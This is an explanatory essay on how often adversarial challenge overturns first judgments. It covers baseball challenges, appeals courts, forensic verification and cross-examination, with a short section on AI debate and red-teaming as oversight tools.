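# How often adversarial challenge overturns a first judgment, and what this means for AI oversight

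## What does an overturn rate measure?

Many institutions check their conclusions by letting someone contest them. A convicted defendant appeals to a higher court, a second forensic examiner rechecks a fingerprint match, and researchers whose paper was rejected reply to its reviewers. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use the same kind of check on their systems. Each procedure starts with an initial judgment, the conclusion someone reached before hearing any challenge. That judgment then undergoes adversarial scrutiny, which is examination by someone whose task or interest is to show that it is wrong. The easiest result to count is the overturn rate, the share of challenged judgments that the challenge changes.

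A low overturn rate can mean that the initial judgments were sound or that the scrutiny was too weak to find their faults. Jon Newman, a US appeals judge and former trial judge, recalls a similar ambiguity in *A Study of Appellate Reversals* (1992). At a judicial workshop, a trial judge argued that a reversal rate of about 14% proved something was seriously wrong, because either trial judges were making too many errors or appeals judges were reversing too many sound decisions. Newman replied that the rate supported neither charge, since both groups might be doing well if the reversed cases were close calls on which reasonable judges differ.

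In *Why Appeals Courts Rarely Reverse Lower Courts*, Edwards (2019) notes that roughly 90% of appeals leave the lower court's ruling in place, and asks whether trial judges rarely err or appeals judges fail to correct their errors. In *The Futility of Appeal*, Guthrie and George look for explanations in which cases people appeal, judges' attitudes, and a general human preference for leaving things as they are. All of these could contribute at once, and the overturn rate alone is not enough to tell them apart.

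### The arithmetic

Suppose that every judgment is either right or wrong, and that an observer has the ground truth, meaning knowledge of the right answer that does not depend on the process under test. Three quantities then fix the overturn rate, r:

- e is the share of challenged judgments that are wrong;
- d, the detection rate, is the share of wrong judgments that the challenge changes to right ones;
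- f, the false overturn rate, is the share of correct judgments that the challenge changes to wrong ones.

Overturned errors make up e·d of all challenged judgments, and overturned correct judgments make up (1 − e)·f. Adding them gives the overturn rate:

r = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Subtracting them gives the net correction, which is the errors a challenge removes minus the errors it introduces, as a share of all judgments challenged:

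net correction = e·d − (1 − e)·f

Two invented processes, each with 1,000 challenged judgments and an overturn rate of 8%, show how far the two results can part.

| | Low-error process | High-error process |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the challenge | 100 (e = 10%) | 400 (e = 40%) |
| Wrong judgments put right | 71 of 100 (d = 71%) | 56 of 400 (d = 14%) |
| Correct judgments made wrong | 9 of 900 (f = 1%) | 24 of 600 (f = 4%) |
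| Overturned in all | 80 (r = 8%) | 80 (r = 8%) |
| Wrong after the challenge | 38 | 368 |
| Net correction | 6.2% | 3.2% |

The challenge removes most of the mistakes in the low-error process but leaves more than a third of all judgments wrong in the high-error process. An auditor who had only the two overturn rates could not tell which process was which. The overturn rate r does limit net correction, which must lie between −r and r. An overturn rate of 8% could therefore mean anything from 80 fewer errors per thousand judgments to 80 more.

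Overturns single out errors only if d is larger than f. The share of overturned judgments that were wrong is e·d / r, which exceeds e, the share wrong among all challenged judgments, only if d is larger than r. Since r is a weighted average of d and f, that requires d to be larger than f. If the two are equal, overturning finds errors no better than random selection would. Of the 80 overturned judgments in each process, 71 (89%) had been wrong in the low-error process and 56 (70%) in the high-error process.

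A challenge can pass this test and still increase the number of errors. If 50 of 1,000 judgments are wrong, a challenge with d at 30% and f at 2% corrects 15 errors but overturns 19 correct judgments. Errors rise from 50 to 54, even though d is fifteen times f. Correct judgments far outnumber wrong ones, so even a small false overturn rate can outweigh the corrections. A challenge reduces errors only if e·d exceeds (1 − e)·f, which is much harder to achieve when the initial judgments are already good.

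The formula assumes that a question has only two possible answers. When there are more, a challenge can also replace one wrong answer with another, which raises r without correcting anything. The formula also assumes that a right answer exists. Newman read one appeals court's reversals over two years and had the impression that the overwhelming proportion came from disagreement on a reasonably debatable point of law. For such rulings, it is hard to say what e would measure.

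### Which judgments get challenged

In the formula, e is the share of challenged judgments that were wrong, and people seldom choose at random what to challenge. Baseball is an unusually simple example. The umpire behind home plate calls each pitch that the batter lets pass a strike or a ball, according to whether it crossed an imaginary zone over the plate. Since the 2026 season, players in the US major leagues have been able to challenge these calls, and a camera-based tracking system then settles them. The tracked zone is the official one for a challenge, so d is 100% and f is zero, leaving aside any measurement error. The formula then reduces to r = e, and the overturn rate is the share of challenged calls that were wrong.

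Over the first season, players made 10,557 challenges and won 5,686 of them, or 54%, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). That rate covers only the calls players chose to challenge, so it is not the umpires' error rate on all calls. Three weeks into the season, when the success rate was also 54%, players had challenged only 2.6% of ball and strike calls, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. Together, these figures imply that challenges had overturned about 1.4% of all calls. The umpires' error rate was at least that high, since some of the unchallenged calls may also have been wrong.

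Players choose their challenges carefully because each team starts with two and loses the right to challenge after two failures, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*. Success rates also vary with who challenges. The Associated Press reports rates of 59% for catchers, 49% for batters and 40% for pitchers, all against the same group of umpires. The player with the highest success rate doesn't necessarily get the most calls corrected. Among catchers with at least 75 challenges, J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia had the highest success rate, 81%. William Contreras of Milwaukee succeeded only 57% of the time, but he challenged more often than any other catcher and got the most calls reversed, 105.

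Something similar happens in court. Newman describes a sort of market in which losing parties accept most judgments and appeal those with a reasonable prospect of reversal. The same 491 reversals amounted to 24% of the appeals his court decided and about 1% of the cases the trial courts had closed. But appeals have no two-strike rule, and high stakes can draw in weak challenges as well as strong ones. In *Deference Realities*, a study of how US federal agencies fare when someone contests their reading of a statute, Stiglitz (2026) points out that a regulation costing an industry over $100 million a year may be worth fighting even with less than a 1% chance of success. Selection by merit raises e among the challenged judgments and selection by stakes lowers it, so a reader can't tell from the overturn rate alone which effect is larger.

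Stiglitz uses a method from the economist Charles Manski to estimate how much the unchallenged judgments could matter. The method is to calculate the rate assuming the agency would have lost every unlitigated case, then again assuming it would have won every one. The true rate lies somewhere between the two. This range is useful when challenges are nearly universal, as Stiglitz argues they are for important federal regulations. For the early baseball figures it would be too wide to tell us much, running from 1.4% of calls wrong to almost 99%.

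### How much the reviewer defers

A standard of review is a rule about how readily a reviewer should replace someone else's judgment. US appeals courts review questions of law *de novo*, with no deference to the trial court, but let findings of fact stand unless they are clearly erroneous. In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) describes these doctrines as lawmakers' attempts to divide authority according to what each court does best.

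Deference lowers both d and f, so r falls while e stays the same. If a more deferential standard halved both rates in the low-error process above, the overturn rate would drop from 8% to 4%. The initial judgments would still be wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, but 69 errors would survive the challenge instead of 38. Someone watching only the overturn rate might wrongly conclude that the initial judgments had improved.

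Deference can also help. In the example where a challenge raised errors from 50 to 54, suppose that a stricter threshold for overturning cut the corrections from 15 to 10 and the spoiled judgments from 19 to 4. Errors would then fall from 50 to 44, and the overturn rate would be 1.4% instead of 3.4%. Huang raises the possibility that ordering overworked courts to review more searchingly than their resources allow might introduce errors instead of correcting them.

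Stiglitz uses a small model to show the effect of deference. An agency's reading of a statute is rated for boldness from 0 to 1. Each judge has a tolerance on the same scale and rejects any reading bolder than that. Deference raises every judge's tolerance by the same amount. If tolerances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an agency that weighs boldness against its chance of winning will choose 0.5 and lose half its cases. If deference then adds 0.2 to each tolerance, only judges whose original tolerance was below 0.3 still reject the reading, so the overturn rate falls from 50% to 30% even though the decision under review hasn't changed.

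However, the agency may respond to deference by reading the statute more boldly. In the same example, its best choice is then a reading at 0.6, and the overturn rate settles at 40%. The agency uses the deference partly to win more often and partly to take greater liberties with the statute. The selection of cases that reach judgment can hide the change altogether. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the private lawsuits people fight to the end are the close ones whatever the legal standard, so a new standard may leave the win rate unchanged. Stiglitz doubts that this applies much to agency rules, since most important ones end up in court anyway.

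Practice is less tidy than the model. Stiglitz used language models to pick out about 28,000 decisions on agencies' readings of statutes from some 500,000 published federal decisions, and found no consistent link between the official degree of deference and how often the agencies won. Agencies may have adapted, but Stiglitz leans towards the explanation that judges with crowded dockets defer in ordinary cases whatever the doctrine, and that in the few cases they care about, they can justify the result they prefer under any doctrine.

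Scrutiny can loosen while the official standard stays the same. From 2002, a surge in immigration appeals raised the caseloads of two federal appeals courts by more than 40%. Huang found that reversal rates in these courts' unrelated civil appeals fell by about four percentage points over three years, from roughly 10% in one court and 13% in the other, while rates in the remaining courts held steady. The number of civil appeals showed the same gradual decline in all the courts, so a sudden change in the quality of the cases is unlikely to explain the drop.

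The finding is suggestive but not settled. In *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, Howell (2026) tested the reverse case, whether state appeals courts overturned decisions more often after legislatures gave them extra judges. The estimated overturn rate rose by half a percentage point per added judge, but the margin of error included both no effect and a substantial one. Howell also reproduced Huang's result from Huang's own data but could not reproduce it from a different database of opinions, and attributes the failure to the quality of that database.

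Overturn rates are even less reliable for comparing reviewers. Huang notes that the court with the higher reversal rate could be the more deferential one, if more of the appeals it receives deserve to succeed. If courts never overturn correct judgments, a court that catches only 40% of errors will overturn 20% of the judgments it reviews when half the appeals are well founded. A court that catches 80% of errors will overturn 8% when a tenth of the appeals are well founded.

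### Three features of scrutiny

People use words such as "review", "challenge" and "second opinion" loosely, for processes that can differ in three features. These features vary independently and affect d and f differently.

One is whether the challenger wants the opposite result. The losing side in a lawsuit does, but a laboratory colleague who repeats an examination may not. A stake in the outcome gives the challenger a reason to search hard for faults, which should raise d, but also a reason to press objections without merit, which raise f if the reviewer accepts them. The challenger may sincerely believe these objections. Spamann (2024) found that law students became biased towards the side they had to represent after 40 minutes or less of work on a case, and that a simple intervention did not remove the bias. In baseball, players' misplaced confidence does little damage because a measuring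 system rejects their bad challenges, but a human reviewer might accept some.

The overturn rate also depends on whether the reviewer knows the first conclusion. Edwards had law students and political science majors decide appeals, and randomly varied which side had won in the lower court. The lower court's result therefore held no information about the merits, yet it significantly influenced who won on appeal. Edwards estimates that this bias may inflate the rate at which real appeals courts affirm by as much as 7%, though students in an experiment are an imperfect substitute for judges. Some forensic laboratories remove this bias with blind review, in which the second examiner does not know the first conclusion. But when initial judgments are usually right, the first conclusion is decent evidence, and a reviewer who doesn't know it will disagree with more of the correct ones.

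The remaining feature is whether the person who made the original decision also rules on the challenge. A peer reviewer who reconsiders a score after reading the authors' reply is judging their own possible mistake, so they know the matter well but also have a position to defend. A different decider has no such position but may have other leanings. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2024) examined more than 400,000 US federal appeals from 1985 to 2020 and found that panels with more judges appointed by Democratic presidents were systematically more likely to reverse. An overturn rate can therefore partly reflect who reviewed the decisions.

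| Form of scrutiny | Challenger wants the opposite result? | Reviewer knows the first conclusion? | Original decider decides again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge to a baseball call | Yes | Makes no difference to the measurement | No |
| Appeal to a higher court | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blind forensic re-examination | No | No | No |
| Authors' reply to a peer reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the reviewer's own score |
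| AI debate before a judge who has already answered | Yes, for at least one debater | Yes | Yes |

### Challenge as a safeguard for AI

The last row of the table covers a newer use of adversarial scrutiny, the oversight of AI systems. People can supervise an AI system directly as long as they can check its work. That becomes difficult when the system knows more than they do about the question, or when its output is a long proof or computer program that would take an expert weeks to check. The overseer then has to judge an answer without being able to derive it, and other AI systems might supply objections the overseer would not have thought of.

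In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, who then decides. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. The experimenter may assign that answer; in open consultancy, the adviser chooses it. A critic is an AI model that assesses another model's answer and reports its objections to the judge. Red-teaming means assigning people or AI systems to look for failures in a system, plan or safety claim before anyone relies on it.

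These methods differ on the three features as much as courts and laboratories do. A debater defends an opposing answer, while a critic may not have one. A red team can find a serious fault without changing the decision, because whoever commissioned the exercise may go ahead anyway. The number of faults found is therefore not an overturn rate.

Experimenters can measure d and f for an AI judge by using questions whose answers they already know. In actual use, an overseer often won't know the answers and can measure only r. As AI systems improve, it also takes a lower rate of wrongly overturned answers for a challenge to do more harm than good. If 1% of a system's answers are wrong and the challenge catches 70% of those, it adds more errors than it removes when it persuades the judge to reject more than about 0.7% of the correct answers.

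## How often does a second forensic examiner contradict the first?

Like an AI overseer, a forensic laboratory can't look up the right answer when an examiner concludes that a bullet came from a particular gun or a fingerprint from a particular finger. The usual safeguard is verification, in which a second examiner looks at the same evidence before the laboratory reports a result. Only some verifiers know the first conclusion, so researchers can see how much that knowledge matters.

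### How examiners compare and verify

A gun leaves marks on the ammunition it fires. Spiral grooves in the barrel mark the bullet. The cartridge case, which holds the powder, picks up marks from the firing pin and from the breech face, the flat surface that holds the cartridge in place. Cases from Glock pistols usually also have an aperture shear mark, a band of fine lines that forms when the case scrapes the edge of the firing-pin hole.

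An examiner starts with class characteristics, the features that guns of one design share, such as caliber and the number of grooves. A clear difference rules the gun out. If the class characteristics agree, the examiner puts the item beside one from a test shot under a comparison microscope and looks for individual characteristics, which come from random imperfections in the metal. The profession has no numerical threshold for a match. Its usual criterion requires more agreement than the best seen between items from different guns. The examiner can also report an exclusion, meaning that a different gun fired the item, or an inconclusive result.

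Fingerprint examiners compare a latent print, left unintentionally at a crime scene, with a clearer print taken from a known person. They first decide whether the latent print has enough detail to use, then choose among the same three answers. One real difference between the prints can justify an exclusion, but a match requires enough matching features.

In ordinary verification, the second examiner can read the first examiner's notes and conclusions. In blind verification, managers hide them, as *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes for firearms work in Houston. Blind verification is less common. The Bullet Black Box Working Group's *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025) gives survey answers from 49 practicing firearms examiners. Only 12% worked for agencies that always required blind verification, 27% for agencies that always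 required non-blind verification, and 61% for agencies that verified only some decisions.

### Blind and non-blind review in a Dutch laboratory

Mattijssen and colleagues (2020) compared blind and non-blind review of real cases at the Netherlands Forensic Institute. Reviewers disagreed with 42.3% of the proposed conclusions when they hadn't seen them and 12.5% when they had, according to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, which helps lawyers contest scientific evidence.

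According to the summary, the odds of disagreement were about five times as high under blind review as under non-blind review. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. They were 0.73 (42.3 / 57.7) for blind review and 0.14 (12.5 / 87.5) for non-blind review. The share of conclusions in dispute was about 3.4 times as high, at 42.3% compared with 12.5%.

*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that blinding had a stronger effect when the first examiner outranked the reviewer, for example by being permitted to testify in court. After a disagreement, the odds that an examiner's proposal became the laboratory's final conclusion were about 2.5 times higher for higher-status examiners. That would raise an even chance of prevailing to 71%. A blind reviewer can therefore spot an error and still fail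 to change the laboratory's conclusion.

The 42.3% refers to disagreements about the strength of the evidence. In most types of case, the Dutch institute reports a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the marks are if one gun fired both items than if two guns did. Two examiners can both favor the one-gun explanation and still disagree about how strongly the marks support it.

The researchers also had no ground truth, since these were real cases. In terms of the earlier formula, they measured something close to r and could not separate d from f. Reviewers who knew the first conclusion may have let errors through, or they may have dropped weak objections. If the two sets of cases were otherwise similar, the study shows that knowing a colleague's answer makes people much less likely to dispute it, but not how many of the disputes that never happened would have corrected an error.

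A separate test of the same laboratory did have ground truth. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, 2018) describes 21 sets of cartridge cases that Dutch police fired from known pistols and submitted as real casework in 2015 and 2016. The examiners knew that tests might arrive but recognized only three of the sets as tests.

All 53 conclusions agreed with the ground truth, but with so few conclusions, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate ran from zero to 6.8%. The tests used a quick type of examination that does not grade the strength of the evidence. A second examiner had also reviewed every result, so the tests don't measure how much review contributed. Still, the result fits the view that most disputes in the field study were about the strength of the evidence and few were about a wrongly named gun.

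### Fingerprint comparisons with known answers

Fingerprint research gives a better idea of which conclusions a second examiner would contradict. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) built on an earlier test in which 169 examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. About seven months later, they gave 72 of the examiners 25 of their old pairs each, without telling them the pairs were repeats.

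False exclusions, in which an examiner wrongly says that two prints came from different fingers, were common, occurring in 8.8% of the 72 examiners' comparisons of prints from the same finger. By checking how other examiners had judged the same pairs, the researchers estimated that an independent second examiner would repeat 19% of the false exclusions and contradict 81%. If an agency had a second examiner check every exclusion without knowing the first examiner's conclusion, both would wrongly exclude about 1.7% of same-finger pairs (19% of 8.8%).

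A second examiner can contradict the first without correcting them, for example by answering "inconclusive", which signals a problem but doesn't supply the right answer. The retest shows how often examiners did this when they reconsidered their own decisions.

| First decision | Same decision on retest | No firm conclusion | Opposite conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False exclusion (226) | 68 (30%) | 111 (49%) | 47 (21%) |
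| Correct match (265) | 236 (89%) | 20 (8%) | 9 (3%) |
| Correct exclusion (470) | 426 (91%) | 44 (9%) | 0 |
| False match (4) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Examiners dropped 70% of their false exclusions, but replaced only 21% with the correct match. The detection rate d, as defined here, requires a right answer, so it was 21% for this kind of self-check. The 81% for an independent examiner is likewise an upper limit on d. How many of those errors an agency corrects depends on what it does after two examiners disagree.

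A different examiner does better than the original examiner does on a second attempt, partly because some examiners make a disproportionate share of the false exclusions. A verifier chosen at random is therefore likely to be more accurate than the examiner who made the mistake.

Independent examiners also disagree with correct decisions. When the first examiner reported a match and rated the comparison medium or easier, another examiner reproduced the match 85% of the time. For difficult comparisons, this fell to 55%. Nearly all of these matches were correct, and most changed decisions in the study moved to or from "inconclusive".

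Suppose a laboratory blindly verifies 1,000 exclusions, of which 50 are false, and verifiers dispute 81% of the false ones and 20% of the correct ones. They will dispute about 40 errors and 190 correct decisions, so only about one disagreement in six will involve an error. Disputed exclusions would still be false far more often than exclusions picked at random. But a laboratory that automatically adopted the second opinion would overturn many correct decisions.

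### Why nobody repeated the false matches

The most encouraging result in the fingerprint study is that no false match was repeated when the same pair of prints was judged again, since a false match can send the wrong person to prison. Five examiners made six false matches in the initial test, a rate of 0.1%. Other examiners judged those six pairs 143 times and never called a match, reaching 116 exclusions and 27 inconclusives. In the retests, the examiners responsible for four of the six errors saw the same pairs again, and none repeated the mistake.

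These errors therefore seem to come from individual lapses rather than from pairs of prints that would deceive most examiners. False matches are probably also easier to catch than false exclusions, because a second examiner can reject a false match after noticing one clear discrepancy, but must find enough agreement to overcome an apparent difference before correcting a false exclusion.

Six errors are very few to generalize from. Even if examiners repeated half of their false matches, there would be a 6% chance of seeing no repeats in four attempts. The test also differed from casework, because participants knew it was a test and could not return to earlier decisions. Ulery and colleagues say that their estimates apply to blind verification, not to non-blind verification.

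The study behind the Bullet Black Box Working Group's recommendations found similar results for firearms. In 3,156 bullet comparisons, no second examiner reproduced a false match. Examiners contradicted each other, one reporting a match and the other an exclusion, less than 1% of the time. However, at most four people saw any one set of bullets, so a false match had few chances to recur. Two of the 49 participants made more than half of the false matches, so the choice of verifier is important.

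### A false match that passed three checks

Three examiners in Rhode Island's state crime laboratory made the same false match. The state's crime laboratory commission brought in Ronald Nichols, a firearms examiner and consultant, to find out how it happened. His *Report of Findings* (Nichols, 2024) identifies the examiners only by number.

In 2021, Examiner 2 received 13 fired cartridge cases and a Glock pistol. The examiner correctly concluded that one gun had fired all 13, but then compared one of them with test shots from the Glock and wrongly declared a match, which Examiner 3 verified.

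On April 15, 2022, a national center that compares images of ballistic evidence issued a lead linking the 13 cases to the right gun, a different Glock that another New England agency had recovered. Such leads go to investigators and are sometimes wrong, so an examiner must confirm them under a microscope. Nobody pursued this one, which Nichols thought understandable because the laboratory had already identified another gun and confirmed that identification.

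By 2024 Examiner 2 could not testify, so the laboratory had Examiner 3, who had verified the original match, examine the evidence again. Examiner 3 reached the same conclusion, and Examiner 1 verified it. The error was discovered only when an examination linked the cartridge cases to the Glock from the other agency.

Nichols found that some lines in the aperture shear marks happened to coincide but formed no pattern that would justify a match. The breech face marks were so different that they could have ruled out the gun at the first stage, and the firing pin impressions also clearly differed. In one of the Dutch tests, several lines in the shear marks on cartridge cases from two different Glocks also coincided, but the examiners told the guns apart by their other marks.

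The Rhode Island laboratory nominally used blind verification for almost every conclusion, but its worksheet appears to have had space for both examiners' results, so the verifier could see what the first examiner had decided. The laboratory also had only three firearms examiners, which made it hard to keep a case secret. Examiner 1 told Nichols that Examiner 2 had mentioned in conversation that this case was a match. Examiner 3 had endorsed the conclusion in 2021, so he couldn't be blind to it in 2024.

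The match had passed three checks, but none was reliably independent of the one before. Nichols blamed a lack of diligence, probably compounded by confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. The case was investigated because of the error, so it can't show how often non-blind verification fails. Nichols re-examined 14 other cases and found no more false matches, but the sample was small and not random.

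### The 2023 proficiency test

Firearms examiners regularly take proficiency tests, many of them from a company called Collaborative Testing Services. Error rates on these tests are usually 1% or less. In one 2023 test, the company sent examiners test shots from a gun and four other bullets, none of which that gun had fired. One of the four came from an obviously different type of gun, and all but a few examiners excluded it. For the other three, Scurich and Albright give these totals:

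| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Match (false) | 161 | 19.2% |
| Exclusion (correct) | 272 | 32.4% |
| Inconclusive | 407 | 48.5% |

About 22% of the examiners made at least one false match. Excluding inconclusive answers, 37% of the answers were wrong.

The result also qualifies the finding that examiners rarely repeat one another's false matches, because dozens of people made the same mistake about bullets from the same two guns. If about a fifth of examiners would call a match on such a bullet, a blind verifier drawn from the same group would repeat a colleague's false match about a fifth of the time. That is close to the 19% estimated for false exclusions of fingerprints.

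The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, the field's leading professional body, set up a committee to investigate. The committee ruled out swapped samples and attributed the errors to the examiners' decisions (AFTE, 2024). Some participants had assumed that at least one bullet must match. One believed that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers and chose the nearest definite one. Others had treated a lack of clear disagreement as agreement.

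Scurich and Albright argue that the test was also flawed. Marks varied from shot to shot even with the same gun, so some examiners received better evidence than others. One committee member bought two kits and found that the bullets in one supported a definite conclusion while those in the other did not. The 19.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often examiners make false matches in casework. Still, examiners can also be led to expect a match in casework, for example when police send in a suspect's gun and ask the laboratory to match it.

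One participant who made a false match said that a colleague had verified it without being blind and had agreed with no further discussion.

### Is non-blind verification worse than none?

Scurich and Albright conclude, partly from this account, that non-blind verification tends to reinforce errors and that laboratories should abandon it. They call it "worse than ineffective" to the extent that it gives the impression that a second examiner reached the same conclusion independently.

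The profession's replies put more weight on individual mistakes. AFTE's committee recommended changes to the test and better education about laboratory policies. Nichols argued that error rates in studies describe the people who made the errors, not the discipline. He also argued that the Rhode Island laboratory's procedures were standard and adequate, and management had told him that the same procedures had caught an earlier critical misidentification. He doubted that a laboratory with so few examiners could make every verification blind, and he saw value in letting colleagues work together. He suggested having a nearby laboratory verify a random selection of cases blind.

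One meaning of "worse than none" is that non-blind verification leaves more wrong conclusions than having no second examiner. This would happen only if verifiers introduced more errors than they corrected, or if first examiners became careless because they expected a colleague to catch their mistakes. Both are possible, but none of the evidence here measures either. The earlier catch in Rhode Island suggests that d is above zero, though it is a single case reported by the laboratory's own management.

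The Dutch reviewers who knew the first conclusion still disputed one in eight, about 30% as often as blind reviewers did. If knowing the first conclusion suppresses justified and unjustified disputes equally, and blind verification catches 81% of errors, then non-blind verification would catch about 24%. This estimate is very rough, and the true number could be quite different, because the 81% comes from fingerprints and the 30% from disputes about the strength of firearms evidence. But it shows how non-blind verification could be much weaker than blind review and still remove some errors.

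The other meaning concerns how much people trust the result. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reported matches are wrong. On the same rough figures, non-blind verification would leave 15 errors and blind verification would leave 4. Jurors who took "a second examiner confirmed it" to mean an independent check would expect 4 errors when there were 15. With no verification, jurors who knew the basic error rate would correctly expect 20. The non-blind check would reduce errors, but people would trust the remaining wrong matches more than they should.

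That is the better argument for "worse than none", and the Rhode Island case gives it some support. The confirmed match made the correct lead look false, so a weak check may have helped to block a stronger one. But an unverified match might have had the same effect, and Scurich and Albright do not measure how far verification misleads courts. They also acknowledge that the Dutch study did not test accuracy, and they call for more research on how well verification works.

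The evidence therefore suggests that non-blind reviewers object much less often than blind ones. Non-blind review could plausibly be worse than no review where people mistake it for an independent check, but it has not been shown to lead to more errors. The most direct remedy is to make more verification blind and stop describing the rest as independent. Abandoning non-blind checks without replacing them could lose some corrections.

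The Bullet Black Box Working Group, whose members included Nichols and the president of AFTE, took a similar position in 2025. It unanimously recommended that agencies verify every comparison decision, including inconclusive ones, with blind verification "preferred when possible" and used for at least a portion of cases. Under its recommendations, examiners should not choose their own verifiers, and agencies should rotate or randomize assignments where practical. The verifier should preferably be someone the first examiner has not consulted, and should record a conclusion before the two discuss the case. Recording it first at least preserves evidence of any original disagreement if the higher-status examiner then prevails.

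Blind verification may be difficult to put into practice. Most laboratories' attempts are not fully blind, according to the *Blind Verifications Assessment* (2025) from OSAC, a US body that develops forensic standards. OSAC's firearms subcommittee gave high priority to research on how blind a verification needs to be.

The Rhode Island laboratory's rule was to report an unresolved disagreement between examiners as inconclusive. Nichols objected that this is not a compromise when one examiner sees a match and the other sees an exclusion, because both think the evidence is good enough for a firm answer. He proposed a third independent examination or an outside consultant.

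The working group also wants agencies to record how often verifiers disagree and how each dispute ends. A laboratory could use those records to calculate its own disagreement and overturn rates. To learn how many of the changed conclusions were corrections, it would also need cases with known answers, such as the disguised tests in Houston that Neuman, Hundl and colleagues describe in *Blind testing in firearms* (2022).

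## Do trials and appeals find the wrong verdicts?

Even when a second examiner agrees with a forensic conclusion, the defense lawyer can still challenge it by questioning the examiner in front of the jury and calling another expert to disagree. John Henry Wigmore, an influential American scholar of evidence law, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". The reasoning is that a witness tells the story one side wants told, and only the other side has a strong motive to look for what it leaves out.

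The US Supreme Court has relied on this argument when admitting evidence it knew to be risky. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), it allowed a government informant's testimony, trusting cross-examination and a properly instructed jury to expose a liar. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), it told federal judges to screen scientific evidence, but named "vigorous cross-examination" and contrary evidence as the traditional ways to attack weak evidence that judges admit.

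None of this works unless a lawyer notices the flaw and the jurors can tell a sound objection from an unsound one.

### Forensic testimony at the trials of innocent people

Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, examined transcripts of 137 trials in which forensic analysts testified for the prosecution and the defendant was convicted but later cleared by DNA testing. In 82 of these trials (60%), an analyst gave invalid testimony, meaning a conclusion that misstated the scientific data or had no data behind it. The invalid testimony came from 72 analysts in 25 states, so a few bad analysts can't explain the problem.

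An Illinois jury convicted Gary Dotson of rape in 1979 after hearing misleading testimony of this kind. An analyst told the jury that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which only 11% of white people have. But the victim also had type B blood, and her fluids were mixed into the sample. The type B substances could have come entirely from her and hidden the man's type, so the analyst should have said that any man could have been the source. A lawyer might have exposed the problem by asking about the victim's blood type, but only one who understood the test would have known to ask.

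Microscopic hair comparison raised a different problem because nobody had collected data on how common particular hair features are. The analyst in Timothy Durham's case therefore had no basis for testifying that hair of a certain reddish-yellow hue occurs in about 5% of people. Garrett and Neufeld found invalid testimony in 25 of the 65 trials with hair comparison and 57 of the 100 with blood-type evidence.

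Defense lawyers rarely cross-examined analysts about the invalid statements. Defense experts testified in only 19 of the trials, partly because courts routinely refuse to pay for them. They testified properly and often pointed out the other side's mistakes. At Gerald Davis's trial in West Virginia, for example, blood results excluded Davis, but the state's analyst attributed them to bacterial contamination. A defense expert, who was paid $100, called it "an absolute medical certainty" that the semen was not Davis's. He was right, but Davis was convicted anyway, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction.

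Judges were reluctant to step in. When Glen Woodall's lawyer tried to exclude a false blood statistic, the judge left the dispute to the jury. At Drew Whitley's trial, the prosecutor told jurors that an analyst had no doubt some hairs were Whitley's, although she had testified that she could not say they were. The defense lawyer objected and asked for a mistrial, but the judge wasn't sure what the analyst had said and told the jurors to rely on their own memories.

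We can't use these trials to estimate how often cross-examination catches bad science, because they all ended in wrongful convictions. Defendants who were acquitted because a cross-examiner exposed bad science are not in the sample. Most of the cases were also rape trials from the 1980s. Garrett and Neufeld don't claim that the invalid testimony caused the convictions, which almost always rested on other evidence as well. In most of these trials, nobody challenged the invalid evidence in cross-examination, so a defender of the method could fairly say it wasn't tested. The lack of challenge is still a serious weakness, because the safeguard depends on an opponent with the knowledge and money to use it.

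A later FBI review suggests that bad hair testimony extended beyond the trials of people later proved innocent. The FBI re-examined its own analysts' work from before 2000, when DNA testing of hair became routine there. In April 2015 it reported erroneous statements in 257 of 268 trials (96%) in which an analyst's testimony helped to implicate the defendant. Of its 28 analysts, 26 made such statements in testimony or reports. Some claimed that a hair could come from only one person, or gave a probability for a match without data to support it.

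The FBI's 96% is much higher than the 38% that Garrett and Neufeld found for hair testimony, but the two figures have different denominators. Garrett and Neufeld counted all trials with hair comparison, including those in which the hair didn't implicate anyone. The FBI's figure also doesn't measure how many verdicts were wrong, since an analyst can exaggerate evidence against a guilty person. It shows that exaggerated claims kept reaching juries for years, even though each defendant had a lawyer with a strong incentive to contest them.

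### Can jurors tell a good objection from a bad one?

In *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, Levett and Kovera (2008) tested whether jurors judge expert evidence better when an opposing expert responds to it. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defense. The transcripts varied in the quality of the research behind this testimony and in whether a prosecution expert testified in reply. Hearing the second expert made jurors more skeptical of expert testimony in general, rather than better at telling good research from poor. It also made them convict more often, even if the prosecution's expert never addressed the defense expert's methods.

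General skepticism raises both the detection rate d and the false overturn rate f. Suppose 10 of 100 expert conclusions are wrong, and an opposing expert leads jurors to reject an extra 20% of the wrong conclusions and an extra 20% of the correct ones. They will reject 2 more wrong conclusions and 18 more correct ones.

Cross-examination may work better when the lawyer knows the science. Austin and Kovera (2015), in *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence*, found that well-informed questions could help mock jurors notice that a study had nothing to compare its results with. A lawyer can explain that flaw in a sentence or two, but a few questions seem less likely to help jurors notice the masking of blood types.

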